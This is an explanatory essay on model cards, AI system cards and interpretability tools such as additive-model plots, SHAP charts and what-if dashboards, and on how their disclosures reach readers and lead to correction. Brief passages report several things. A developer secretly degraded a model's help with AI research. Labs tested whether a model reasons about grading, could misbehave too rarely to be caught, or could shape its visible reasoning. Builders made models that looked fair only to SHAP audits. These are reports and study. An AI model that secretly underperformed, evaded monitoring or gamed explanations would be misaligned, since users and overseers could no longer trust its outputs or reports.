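# Model cards and interpretability interfaces as transparency tools, and how their value depends on readers

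## What model cards and interpretability interfaces are, and how disclosure could lead to oversight

Model cards and interpretability interfaces give people information about an AI system that they could not easily get by using it. A model card is a structured document that a developer publishes with an AI model, describing the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. An interpretability interface is a display or dashboard that shows which inputs, or what activity inside the model, produced an output. Supporters of both tools hope they will lead to oversight, meaning that someone detects a fault in an AI system and can then get the developer to correct, restrict or withdraw it.

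Model cards began as a response to poor documentation of errors in machine-learning systems. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, had found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and their documentation, where it existed, gave little information about such errors. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to every machine-learning model they release. One of its sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. The card lists adding cartoon smiles to pictures as a use and rules out emotion detection. Its error rates by age and sex show that the program's "smiling" labels are wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A shop hoping to measure its customers' happiness would learn from the card that the program is unsuitable.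 Model cards have since become routine at some large companies. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index listed more than fifty in November 2026.

A system card is the longer report that AI companies publish with a major model, covering capability tests, safety tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same language model, is 319 pages long. Its subjects range from the model's skill at hacking to its replies to users who talk about suicide.

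In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* ("XAI" means explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 members of the British public an interpretability interface for a model that assesses photographs of skin lesions. Beside each photograph, the interface displayed a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a second score for how closely the photograph resembled the model's training data, and a heat map of the regions that most influenced the prediction. Other interfaces draw on activity deeper inside a model. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) built one for people who design their own chatbots. After the designer writes instructions for the chatbot, a circular chart shows how empathetic, toxic or sycophantic (given to flattery) the chatbot is likely to be, before anyone has talked to it.

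The two tools overlap, since a model card can report interpretability findings. Anthropic's staff examined the internal activity of Mythos 5 and reported in its system card that when the model took reckless or destructive actions for a user, it was aware that they were transgressive. Readers of the card see that conclusion but not the display behind it. In general, though, a card describes a model's average behavior, which helps people decide whether to adopt it, while an interface like the skin-lesion display concerns the one output a user is looking at.

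### Who the readers are

Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to have a wide audience, including engineers, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use a card to seek a remedy. Interpretability interfaces could have a similarly wide audience. These readers want different things from disclosure, and they differ even more in what they can do about a fault they find.

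| Reader | Decision | Available response to a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Developer building a product on someone else's model | Whether the model suits the product, and which safeguards to add | Add a filter, drop a feature or switch models |
| Buyer, such as a hospital or a school district | Whether to adopt the system, and on what terms | Refuse it, or write conditions into the contract |
| Professional who uses the outputs | Whether to accept this output, for this patient or applicant | Overrule it |
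| Ordinary user | Whether to believe an answer, or to use the system at all | Check elsewhere, complain or stop |
| Auditor | Which of the developer's claims to test, and whether they hold | Report the findings |
| Regulator | Whether the developer has met its legal duties | Order a change or a withdrawal, where the law allows it |
| Journalist | Whether the public should know | Publish |

Only the regulator can compel the original developer to repair the model. Everyone else can avoid the fault or press the developer to fix it, and a large buyer can apply far more pressure than a single user.

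### From publication to correction

Governments have more experience with disclosure in other fields, such as calorie counts on menus and reports on toxic pollution. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) describes an "action cycle" that such policies must complete. People must see the new information, understand it and use it in their choices, and then the company must notice the changed choices and respond in a way that serves the policy's goal. For AI, the developer publishes the information, and a reader finds it, reads the relevant part and understands it. The reader then makes a different decision as a result, and finally someone corrects the fault.

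Disclosure can't lead to oversight if the information isn't published. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google repeated a promise to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Gemini 2.5 Pro still had no model card, a week after a spokesperson had called one "forthcoming". Google has since published one. Finding published information can also take work. The entry for known limitations in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) is a single sentence referring readers to the earlier *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), which in turn refers them to the card for Gemini 3 Pro.

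It is harder to see from outside whether readers understand a model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), a card from September, lists "+5.4pp" for multilingual safety and notes that lower is better. This means the model did 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor in an automated test across several languages. The company calls the change slight and adds that its reviewers found that the losses across its automated safety tests were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. Because the table gives only changes, a reader cannot tell whether the rate of violations rose from 1% to 6.4% or from 30% to 35.4%. A charity planning a Spanish-language helpline might well decide differently in the two cases.

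This example uses invented numbers to show the effect of several moderate losses in a row. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a model with a known weakness, which the developer has described in the model card.

- 40% of the organisations open the card, which leaves 400.
- Half of those reach the passage on the weakness, which leaves 200.
- 60% of those understand it, which leaves 120.
- Half of those change course, which leaves 60.

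Only 6% of the organisations in this example act, even though no single step fails badly. Fixing one step helps less than one might expect. If all 1,000 opened the card and nothing else changed, 150 would act. Raising each of the four rates by ten percentage points would bring the number to 126, more than double the original 60, without making any step near-perfect.

Some of the organisations that understood the passage but did not change course may have been right, since a weakness in Spanish does not matter to a firm that works only in English. Each rate also applies only to the organisations that completed the previous step. A researcher who pays volunteers to read a card and finds that 60% understand it has therefore not measured the third step, because the people who would have reached that passage unprompted are probably not much like the volunteers. Even after 60 organisations change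 course, the other 940 go on using the model with its weakness until the developer notices and acts.

The calculation also leaves out two routes by which disclosure can work with very few readers, or none.

One expert reader of a model card can warn everyone else. In the original Fable 5 system card, published on 9 June 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it would make the model less effective when users asked for help building the most advanced language models, and that users would not be able to see this. It expected the policy to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The next day the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reposted the passage, crediting Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it. Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Other researchers also protested, and by 11 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible (Willison, 2026).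 It revised the system card the same day. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, researchers noticed the model rerouting their requests. But the original passage ruled out rerouting and described changes that users would not see, so researchers seem more likely to have learned of the policy from the card.

Every step of the chain took place here within two days, and nearly all of Fable 5's users benefited without opening a 319-page document. But this case was easy because the passage was in plain English, the people it affected were AI researchers with large audiences, and the company could reverse the policy quickly. Even then, the company reversed only part of the policy. The restriction stayed, but users can now see when it applies. A higher error rate for speakers of a less common language might sit in a table for years without a reader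 like Willison noticing it.

A developer may also behave better because it has to publish. Weil and colleagues cite research finding that some chemical companies required to disclose their toxic pollution cut it before the press or the public had reacted. An AI company that must publish a test result has a similar reason to improve it before release, and counting the card's readers would not measure that effect. But the same pressure can make a company behave worse. Weil and colleagues warn that hospitals required to disclose only some aspects of patient safety may let the unreported risks grow or turn away high-risk patients. Model cards are vulnerable to this problem because developers mostly write their own. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's usefulness "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)", and recommended outside audits alongside it.

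### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

Much of the evidence on whether disclosure works comes from experiments on how people respond to AI systems, and these experiments measure different things under similar names. Trust is an attitude, roughly the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output, whether or not one claims to trust it. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability.

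Nobody has the time to understand a complex system completely, and *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that researchers still build on, argues that trust guides reliance in those conditions. But trust guides reliance only loosely. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview study, students called AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway, because at two in the morning there was no one else to ask. In a study by Karny and colleagues, a chart of chatbot traits raised users' trust significantly, but users with the chart revised their instructions no differently from users without it. The chart would look successful if judged by a trust questionnaire, but oversight depends on how users behave.

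Measuring only how often people rely on a model doesn't show whether they rely on it when it is right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives two doctors the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. The first doctor accepts those 80. The second accepts 80 at random, which means accepting about 16 wrong recommendations and rejecting about 16 right ones. Both relied on the model 80% of the time, and they might well give the same answers on a trust questionnaire. Only checking each decision against the correct answer can distinguish them.

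Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that made a comparison of this kind. They use "appropriate reliance" to mean the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act on it. Even a comparison with the truth can mislead, because a person who agrees with correct advice may have reached the same answer without it. Most of the experiments therefore asked people for their own answer first, then showed them the AI's advice and let them revise. Researchers could then count how often people who started out wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who started out right kept their answer despite bad advice. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so the results are weaker evidence about doctors, auditors or engineers.

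Outside the laboratory, researchers can often observe only how people behave. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 user replies to chatbot answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The users in the other 71.3% did not necessarily trust the chatbot, as some may have checked elsewhere. Researchers also cannot tell from the transcripts whether users challenged the answers that deserved it.

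Calibration is harder to measure, because the researcher needs to know how well the system performed. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings of fifteen skin-lesion predictions with the model's actual record on those cases, and found that the ratings did not become steadily better calibrated as people saw more predictions. Participants also struggled to separate their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy, which suggests that a questionnaire about one may measure the other. A study's title is a poor guide to what it measured, because researchers blur the terms. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that studies of trust calibration and of appropriate reliance use largely the same measures, such as how often people follow the AI's predictions, although the two ideas are distinct.

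### Three views of what disclosure achieves

Mitchell and colleagues take the view that published documentation lets outsiders judge a model, because readers who have test results in a common format can compare models and pick one that suits their purpose. Karny and colleagues start from the view that showing a model's internal workings lets people check it, since those workings may reveal behaviour that a user has not yet run into. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied eighteen disclosure policies and found that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its audience. They argue that disclosure fails unless someone designs it for a particular reader with a decision to make, an approach they call targeted transparency.

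## The view that published documentation lets outsiders judge a model

People often learn about a model's faults too late to avoid them. When Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, researchers had already found systematic errors in commercial programs for recognising faces and flagging abusive comments, but only after the programs were in use and the people they failed had complained. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that an organisation choosing a model had "no way of understanding the systematic impacts of these models before deploying them". The developer has the model and the test data before anyone else does, and a model card passes on what the developer knows while readers can still choose something else.

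Mitchell and colleagues compare machine learning with the electronics industry, where manufacturers publish datasheets showing how a component performs under different test conditions. Machine learning had no such standard tests and no standard way to report results. If every developer published the same sort of card, a buyer could compare two models on fairness as well as accuracy, and a regulator would know what to ask. They also thought the format would suit legal requirements then under discussion for programs that help decide on benefits, jobs or criminal risk.

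Under this view, most people have little to do. For instance, a hospital's technical staff can read a card on behalf of its doctors. Developers must do more, since they have to run tests that might embarrass them and then publish the results. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that developers would do so willingly, because a card helps customers find the model that best suits them. This gives developers a reason to publish good results but also to withhold bad ones, unless customers learn to treat a missing card as a warning.

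### The nine parts of a model card

The template has nine parts. The right-hand column below gives the answers for the smile detector, one of the two models that Mitchell and colleagues used as examples.

| Part | Question for the reader | Answer for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model, and which version is this? | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto; version 1, 2018 |
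| Intended use | What is it for, and what is it unsuitable for? | Fun applications, finding smiling photos and describing pictures to blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Which people, equipment or surroundings might change how well it works? | Age and gender, which the researchers tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting, which they did not |
| Metrics | Which errors did the developer count, and why those? | Four error rates that together cover both kinds of mistake |
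| Evaluation data | What did the developer test it on? | Part of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs |
| Training data | What did it learn from? | A different part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | How often does it fail for each group, and for each combination of groups? | Separate error rates by age and gender, with margins of error |
| Ethical considerations | Whom could it harm, and what did the developer do about that? | The faces belong to public figures, and the model infers nothing new about them |
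| Caveats and recommendations | What does the developer still not know? | How it performs by race or skin type, or for people who are neither male nor female |

The intended-use section of a model card is based on the warning labels on food and toys. A developer might warn that an image classifier is "for use on black-and-white images only" and point readers to another model that handles colour.

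The choice of metrics matters because readers have different interests. Someone running a surveillance system mainly wants to avoid missing anyone, while the people under surveillance want it not to pick out the wrong person. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend publishing every type of error and explaining which ones the developer tried hardest to reduce. Many models produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which a score counts as a "yes". Raising the threshold usually means fewer false alarms and more misses. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving online cards a slider, so that readers can see the error rates at the threshold they would use.

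Under the proposal, evaluation data should include difficult cases as well as typical ones. If a model is meant for a workplace with a fairly uniform staff, its developer might test it once on people like the staff and again on others, such as children and the elderly. Because companies often treat training data as a trade secret, the proposal allows developers to disclose only its basic make-up by group, which limits what outsiders can learn about why a model fails.

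### Why one error rate is not enough

The template differs most from an ordinary specification sheet in its disaggregated evaluation, which reports test results for each group or condition as well as overall. In an invented example, a developer tests a model on 1,000 people. The model makes errors on 5% of the 900 people in one group (45 errors) and 30% of the 100 people in another (30 errors), so its overall error rate is 7.5%. A buyer who saw only the overall rate would have no reason to suspect that the model fails for 30% of the smaller group.

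Readers can use the two separate rates to estimate how often the model would make errors on their own population. A clinic where 60% of patients belong to the smaller group should expect errors on about 20% of its patients. A buyer who relies on the overall rate can also choose the wrong model. A rival with an 8% error rate in both groups looks slightly worse than this model, whose overall rate is 7.5%, but it would make nearly three-quarters fewer errors on the smaller group.

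Older industries learned this only after people were harmed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that car-safety testers introduced crash-test dummies with typically female proportions only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Drugs tested only on men had led to overdoses in women.

Testing one characteristic at a time can still miss a problem. In the 1970s Emma DeGraffenreid and other Black women sued General Motors for discrimination and lost. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, for factory work. But the women were white and the Black workers were men. A table of error rates can hide a problem in the same way. Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of older men and younger women but only 2% of older women and younger men, and the four groups are the same size. Its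 error rate is then 6% for men, women, older people and younger people alike. Only a table that combines age and sex would show the difference, so the template also includes combined results.

Finer groups also contain fewer people, so their results are less certain. In the first example, 30 errors among 100 people are compatible with a true error rate from about 21% to 39%. With three errors among ten people, the range is about 7% to 65%. The proposal asks developers to publish such ranges, which at least keeps readers from drawing too strong a conclusion from a small sample. Developers also need to know who belongs to which group, and recording people's race or gender raises privacy problems.

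The smile detector's card shows both the strengths and the limits of this approach. All four error rates fall between 4% and 14%, which sounds acceptable for sorting holiday photos. Besides the false "smiling" labels for older men, the breakdown shows that the program misses more real smiles among men as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues suggest using the program where detecting a smile matters more than detecting the absence of one, and perhaps training it further on pictures of older men. But CelebA has no labels for skin type, so readers can learn from the card only that nobody has checked for the kind of fault that Buolamwini found in commercial face recognition.

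The second example is a program made by Jigsaw, a Google unit, that scores how toxic an online comment is. Mitchell and colleagues tested its first and fifth versions on artificial sentences that were identical except for one term for a sexual orientation, gender identity or race. For each term, they measured how well the program separated toxic sentences from harmless ones. Version 1 did badly on several terms, especially "lesbian", "gay" and "homosexual", while version 5 performed much more evenly across terms. A website relying on version 1 might well have hidden harmless comments from gay people talking about their own lives. The card rules out fully automated moderation and warns that the artificial sentences cover only a narrow range of comments.

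The two versions performed so differently that a card for one would have misled users of the other. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers must update the card with every release.

### From model cards to system cards

A smile detector does a single task, so its developer can list the likely uses and test it on the relevant groups. A large language model can write software, give medical advice or carry out tasks on the internet, and no developer could list every use. Companies also put safeguards around these models that change what users can do with them.

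Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, describes two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Under the 2018 template, a developer could only advise readers against a use. Because Anthropic tries to block some uses, readers need to know how well the safeguards work, which they could not learn from a description of the model alone.

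The company replaced that model two months later, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through the new card two days after the release. Its subjects include:

- whether the model could help someone create a biological threat;
- the risks from a model that acts autonomously, and from one whose aims differ from its developer's;
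- its skill at hacking;
- how it responds to harmful requests, including requests to run malicious influence campaigns;
- whether outsiders can hijack it by hiding instructions in material it reads;
- the welfare of the model itself.

The card also covers a report on the model's capabilities by METR, an outside evaluation group. This partly addresses the worry that developers write their own cards, though the developer still publishes the document.

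OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out the same week as the Fable 5.1 card and covers similar risks. OpenAI set up "honeypots", situations that tempt a model to misbehave, and examined whether the model reasons about how it will be graded. A shorter safety overview from OpenAI compares how Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, handle requests for help with fraud or violent attacks, and how consistently they apply limits for users under 18.

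These subjects are very different from error rates for older men. The 2018 template was mainly about the people a model might fail, while much of a system card is about what a powerful model might do or help someone do. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025), a review that included ten actual cards, found the same emphasis in documentation more widely, with developers stressing capability and reliability and neglecting fairness and user autonomy.

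Companies now also correct their cards in public. Two days after publishing the Fable 5 card, Anthropic corrected several mislabelled charts and its statement of which setting gave the model's best result on one test. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. The timing matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving as well elsewhere. OpenAI also expanded its account of the tests' limits, adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The dated change log shows readers what changed, but anyone who made a decision in the first six days had a less complete account.

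Mowshowitz's review supports the view that documentation lets outsiders judge a model, at least when the outsider is an expert. One of its headings is "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", a complaint about how Anthropic handles one of its risk scenarios. Whether or not the complaint is fair, critics can dispute a company's reasoning much more precisely when the company has published it. But Mowshowitz has reviewed many model cards and can concentrate on what is new, which a hospital manager opening one for the first time cannot do.

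### What writing a card does for the writer

Supporters of model cards also argue that making a card is useful even if nobody reads it. To fill in the table of results, a developer has to decide which groups matter, find test data for them and run the model, and will learn in the process that the model fails older men. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that if cards had been standard with releases, teams like the one behind the toxicity program might have found some of its biases earlier. Instead, users of the first version discovered the problem.

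This argument is more convincing for the card's measurements than for its prose sections. A developer can't honestly report an error rate without measuring it, but can write a paragraph on ethical considerations without learning anything new. The two studies below mostly concern the prose sections, so they test the argument where it is weaker.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) found in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* that most published documentation gave ethics little or no attention. They then built a tool called DocML. Data scientists often work in a notebook, a file that mixes code with notes, and DocML opens a panel beside it with a heading for each part of the model card. Hovering over a heading shows a description of what belongs there, and links lead to good examples. The tool also connects parts of the card to the code they describe, and warns users who try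 to export a card with empty sections.

Sixteen people who had built and shared models took part in the experiment. The researchers told all of them about model cards and randomly gave half DocML. Each participant received a notebook and an incomplete card. The researchers had deliberately made the card differ from the code in three places and did not mention this. In the first task, participants chose between two models and completed the card for their choice. In the second, they built a new model from the same data and updated the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

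| | With DocML (8 people) | Without DocML (8 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote about ethics | 3 | 0 |
| Mismatches fixed, out of 24 | 9 | 10 |

Two of the three people who wrote about ethics noted that the model used race and ethnicity. The third described the sensitive information it used and how it might affect two particular groups. Participants without DocML wrote mainly about the model's performance. Six of them left notes in the notebook that were inconsistent with the card, which DocML largely prevented by keeping the notes and card in one place. But DocML did not help people notice the planted errors, and participants with and without it missed more than half.

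The difference on ethics is suggestive, but chance could easily explain it. If DocML had no effect and three of the sixteen would have written about ethics anyway, random assignment would put all three in the DocML group one time in ten. Bhat and colleagues also disclose in a footnote that, because of a technical fault, one of the three who wrote about ethics could use DocML only at the end of the second task. Without that person, the result is two out of seven against none out of eight, which chance alone would produce one time in five.

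Both groups also knew about the proposal and had a card to complete, so the experiment compared two ways of writing a card and can't show what happens to developers who write none. If anything, the group without DocML is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, because eight people had just heard about model cards, worked on one for most of an hour, and wrote nothing about ethics. Any benefit may depend on prompts that appear while people work. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a short laboratory study can't show whether such prompts still work after months of use, when people may have learned to click past them.

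### What developers think but do not write

The writer of a model card may have thought about ethics even if the card doesn't mention it. In *Using Model Cards for ethical reflection on machine learning models*, Nunes, Barbosa and colleagues (2024) asked eight developers to think aloud as they filled in the template, so that the researchers could compare what they said with what they wrote. Each developer designed an imaginary system to either assess lending risk or score university applicants. Beforehand, the researchers gave them a summary of four principles from medical ethics, including avoiding harm and acting justly.

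The developers raised many more doubts aloud than they recorded. They mentioned unwanted consequences 14 times in speech and twice in writing. They sometimes called one of their own design choices unethical when speaking, but never in the card. One participant, working on the loan system, decided to "be a little unethical and ask for the address". A careful reader of the card would have learned that the model might wrongly link address to income and refuse people on that basis, but the card did not present the use of addresses as an ethical problem.

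Another card would have left its readers worse informed, because it contained a contradiction that a bank would have had to notice for itself. The card listed applicants' age among the variables without comment, but it also included the claim that the model would treat all clients equally, "considering only economic factors". Its writer told the interviewer that using age had seemed unfair and that they had removed it.

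Participants were more willing to write advice for other people. Seven of the eight wanted to limit the system's independence, and several cards included advice to have a person review its decisions. That advice is sensible, but it leaves the problem to someone who knows less about the model than its designer. When asked at the end, all eight said they had left out nothing relevant. Nunes and colleagues suggest that the template may have seemed the wrong place for such doubts, or that people were reluctant to commit themselves in writing on sensitive matters. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. Better prompts might fix the first problem but would do little for a developer who fears being blamed.

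The study also cannot show that the card caused the reflection, because it had no comparison group without one. Participants had just read about ethical principles and were talking to an interviewer, and nearly all were already interested in the subject. Nunes and colleagues note that developers in an earlier study, at a private research centre, had at first trusted their own model much more. The card might explain the difference, but so might the participants' education, since their department offered courses touching on the ethics of computing. The participants were also mostly graduate students designing systems that nobody would use. Company employees, who have launch dates and legal departments to consider, could well be more guarded.

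The studies make it harder to treat a card's text as a measure of what its writer considered. Some of the people without DocML may have worried about race without writing it down, in which case the tool changed what people recorded more than what they thought. Neither study examined whether documentation led to a better model. To find out, researchers would need to follow teams building real systems, some with cards and some without, and test the models they released. Bhat and colleagues would have preferred to observe developers for longer, but found too few using model cards to make that feasible.

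The findings also show a tension between the two arguments for model cards. Writing a card helps developers most when they are candid, but developers who expect customers, journalists and lawyers to read it have reasons to hold back. One response is to add a reader inside the company. Nunes and colleagues describe a proposal for internal audits in which auditors examine a development team's model cards, among other documents, before release. An auditor can then ask why age is still on the list of variables while the developer can still remove it.

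## The view that showing a model's internal workings lets people check it

Test results cover only the situations somebody thought to test. The makers of interpretability tools argue that people should also examine how a model produces its outputs, because they may find a fault in the mechanism before it harms anyone.

If a model misbehaves once in every 10,000 uses, a developer who runs 4,000 tests has about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong, yet the fault would occur about 100 times in a million uses. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic considered whether a model could deliberately take a harmful action so rarely that testers never saw it. The company asked Mythos 5.1 to take a harmless action 1% of the time. Without help in making random choices, the model never took the action in 4,000 attempts, so it probably could not use this strategy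 yet. But it was better than every earlier Claude model except one at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Looking inside a model can also help developers find the cause of a fault they have already seen. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe an Anthropic tool that turns a language model's internal activity into English. They used it to study an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had been left in the original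 language. Testing the model's answers would have shown that the language was wrong but given little hint about which examples to fix.

These benefits depend on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. Some displays match the model exactly but can still lead readers to the wrong conclusion, while others only approximate the model and can be wrong about it.

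### Additive-model plots

Some models are simple enough that a few graphs can show everything they do. An additive model (often called a GAM, for "generalized additive model") finds a number for each input separately and adds the numbers together:

score = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … 

Here f₀ is a starting value, and each of the other f's is a curve a reader can look at. For a yes-or-no question, a standard formula turns the total into a probability. In an invented example, a hospital's model starts every patient at −2.0. One patient's age adds 0.9, blood pressure adds 0.3 and an oxygen measurement subtracts 0.6. The total is −1.4, which means a 20% risk of death. Without the oxygen measurement's contribution, the risk would be 31%. A doctor could work out both risks by reading the three contributions off their graphs.

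*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of producing the curves. One popular method, the Explainable Boosting Machine, uses many small decision trees, each of which looks at a single input. The software cycles through the inputs many times, each time growing a tree on one input to correct some of the model's current errors. An input's curve is the sum of its trees.

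When Chang and colleagues used this method to predict deaths in intensive care, the plots revealed a fault in the data. Predicted risk dropped sharply at a value of 332 for the PFratio, which measures how well a patient's body moves oxygen from the air into the blood. Hospital staff had usually not measured the ratio in healthier patients, and someone preparing the data had filled the gaps with the average, which was 332. The model had in effect learned to treat 332 as a sign that a patient was healthy enough not to be tested.

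This fault would probably have raised the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test, because test patients from the same dataset have missing values filled in the same way. But the model could rate a new patient with a measured ratio of 332 as much safer than they were. This is good evidence for the builders' argument, because a person could find the fault by looking at the plot.

Plots of an additive model are faithful by construction because the plotted curves are the model. But equally accurate models can have very different curves. Chang and colleagues trained several additive models to predict reoffending, using COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Race had a strong effect in one model and almost none in another. Risk rose steeply with length of stay in one model but was unrelated to it in another.

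Each of these plots accurately describes its own model. A flat line for race means the model adds nothing for race directly, but it may still get the same information from an input correlated with race, such as a postcode. This can happen when the training software repeatedly picks the most informative input and neglects weaker ones. Chang and colleagues built a version of the Explainable Boosting Machine that trains this way. Its prediction error (measured by cross-entropy, a standard score) was only 0.5% higher overall than the usual version's, but 6% higher for Asian defendants. There were only 31 Asian defendants, so this result alone is weak evidence. In a larger set of census data, the error was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the smallest racial group, which had 271 people.

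A developer could therefore publish an accurate model with a reassuring plot, without meaning to deceive anyone, and an auditor who saw only that plot would not know that a similar model looked much worse. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods that consider each input in turn, because these are more likely to reveal a possible bias. These methods also captured the drop at 332, which a smooth-curve method blurred. The recommendation makes sense for someone searching for problems, but they acknowledge there is no easy way to tell which model represents the causes correctly. An auditor might do better to ask for plots from several equally accurate models and investigate where they disagree.

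### SHAP charts

Many models combine their inputs in ways that a separate curve for each input cannot show. Feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together, with the inputs as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

Suppose a lender's model uses two inputs, A and B, to predict the probability that a borrower will default. The prediction is 0.20 with neither input, 0.50 with A alone, 0.30 with B alone and 0.70 with both. A raises the prediction by 0.30 if it is added first and by 0.40 if it is added after B, so SHAP averages the two and credits A with 0.35.

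| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.15 |

A receives 0.35 and B receives 0.15. A SHAP chart would show these as two bars that together cover the distance from 0.20 to 0.70. With more inputs, each input's share is still the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every possible order. Ten inputs have 3,628,800 orders and 1,024 combinations, so software usually estimates the answer.

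The mathematical case for SHAP is that it is the only method that divides the whole prediction among the inputs and meets three conditions. Two inputs that always add the same amount must get equal credit. An input that never adds anything must get no credit. When two models' predictions are added together, each input's credit for the total must be the sum of its credits for the two predictions.

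Readers can easily read too much into the results. The 0.35 is an average of A's effect in two cases: adding A to nothing raises the prediction by 0.30, and removing A when B is present lowers it by 0.40. It describes only how the model used A. If A is a record of missed payments, the chart does not show that missing payments makes people 35 percentage points more likely to default. Nor does it show that the prediction is right, since the bars would be the same whether this borrower later defaulted or repaid in full.

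*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) raises deeper objections to Shapley values, the credits that the game-theory rule assigns. One concerns what "with A alone" means, since a model that expects two inputs cannot run on one. The software has to fill in B. The two main ways are to average over the values of B that usually go with this borrower's A, or to draw values of B from the whole dataset and ignore A.

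Ignoring A is simpler but can create impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The training data contains no one like this, so the model's prediction may be meaningless, but it still affects the chart. A dishonest developer can also exploit these artificial cases. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who built models that discriminated against real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, which made the models look fair in SHAP explanations.

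Using realistic values of B avoids impossible people, but then the chart depends on which inputs the analyst counts. Suppose B is a person's ethnicity and the lender adds a third input, C, a neighbourhood code that matches ethnicity perfectly. Because C contains no new information, the four predictions above stay the same. But the credit for A rises slightly, to 0.37, while B and C get about 0.07 each, which together is less than the 0.15 that B had alone. An auditor who investigated every sensitive input scoring above 0.10 would investigate ethnicity after seeing the first chart but not the second.

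SHAP also has trouble when inputs matter only in combination. If a model multiplies several independent inputs that each average zero, SHAP gives them all equal credit, even when one is a hundred times larger than another.

Researchers who want to keep SHAP have proposed generating more realistic cases, or giving all the credit to the cause when one input is known to cause another. Kumar and colleagues reply that the second approach makes the result depend heavily on how much the analyst already knows. Researchers also disagree about what the right answer is. Some want a neighbourhood code to receive credit when it stands in for ethnicity, while others consider it absurd to credit an input that the model ignores. Both positions seem reasonable to methodologists asking different questions, so a chart is hard to interpret unless its maker states which version of SHAP produced it.

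Kumar and colleagues find that SHAP works most intuitively for simple additive models with independent inputs, where each input's credit is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. But a reader could already understand these models from a plot.

### What-if dashboards

A what-if dashboard lets the user change an input and see what the model would have predicted. The software runs the model again with the new value, so the answer shown is exactly what the model predicts for that case.

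A dashboard that lets people change a model's inputs can correct a mistake they might make when reading a SHAP chart. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with one input, x, and a score of 2 − (x − 1)². The average score is 0. Someone with x = 1 scores 2, so SHAP gives x a credit of 2. The person might take this large positive number as a reason to increase x. But 2 is the highest possible score, and the dashboard would show that moving to x = 2 lowers it to 1.

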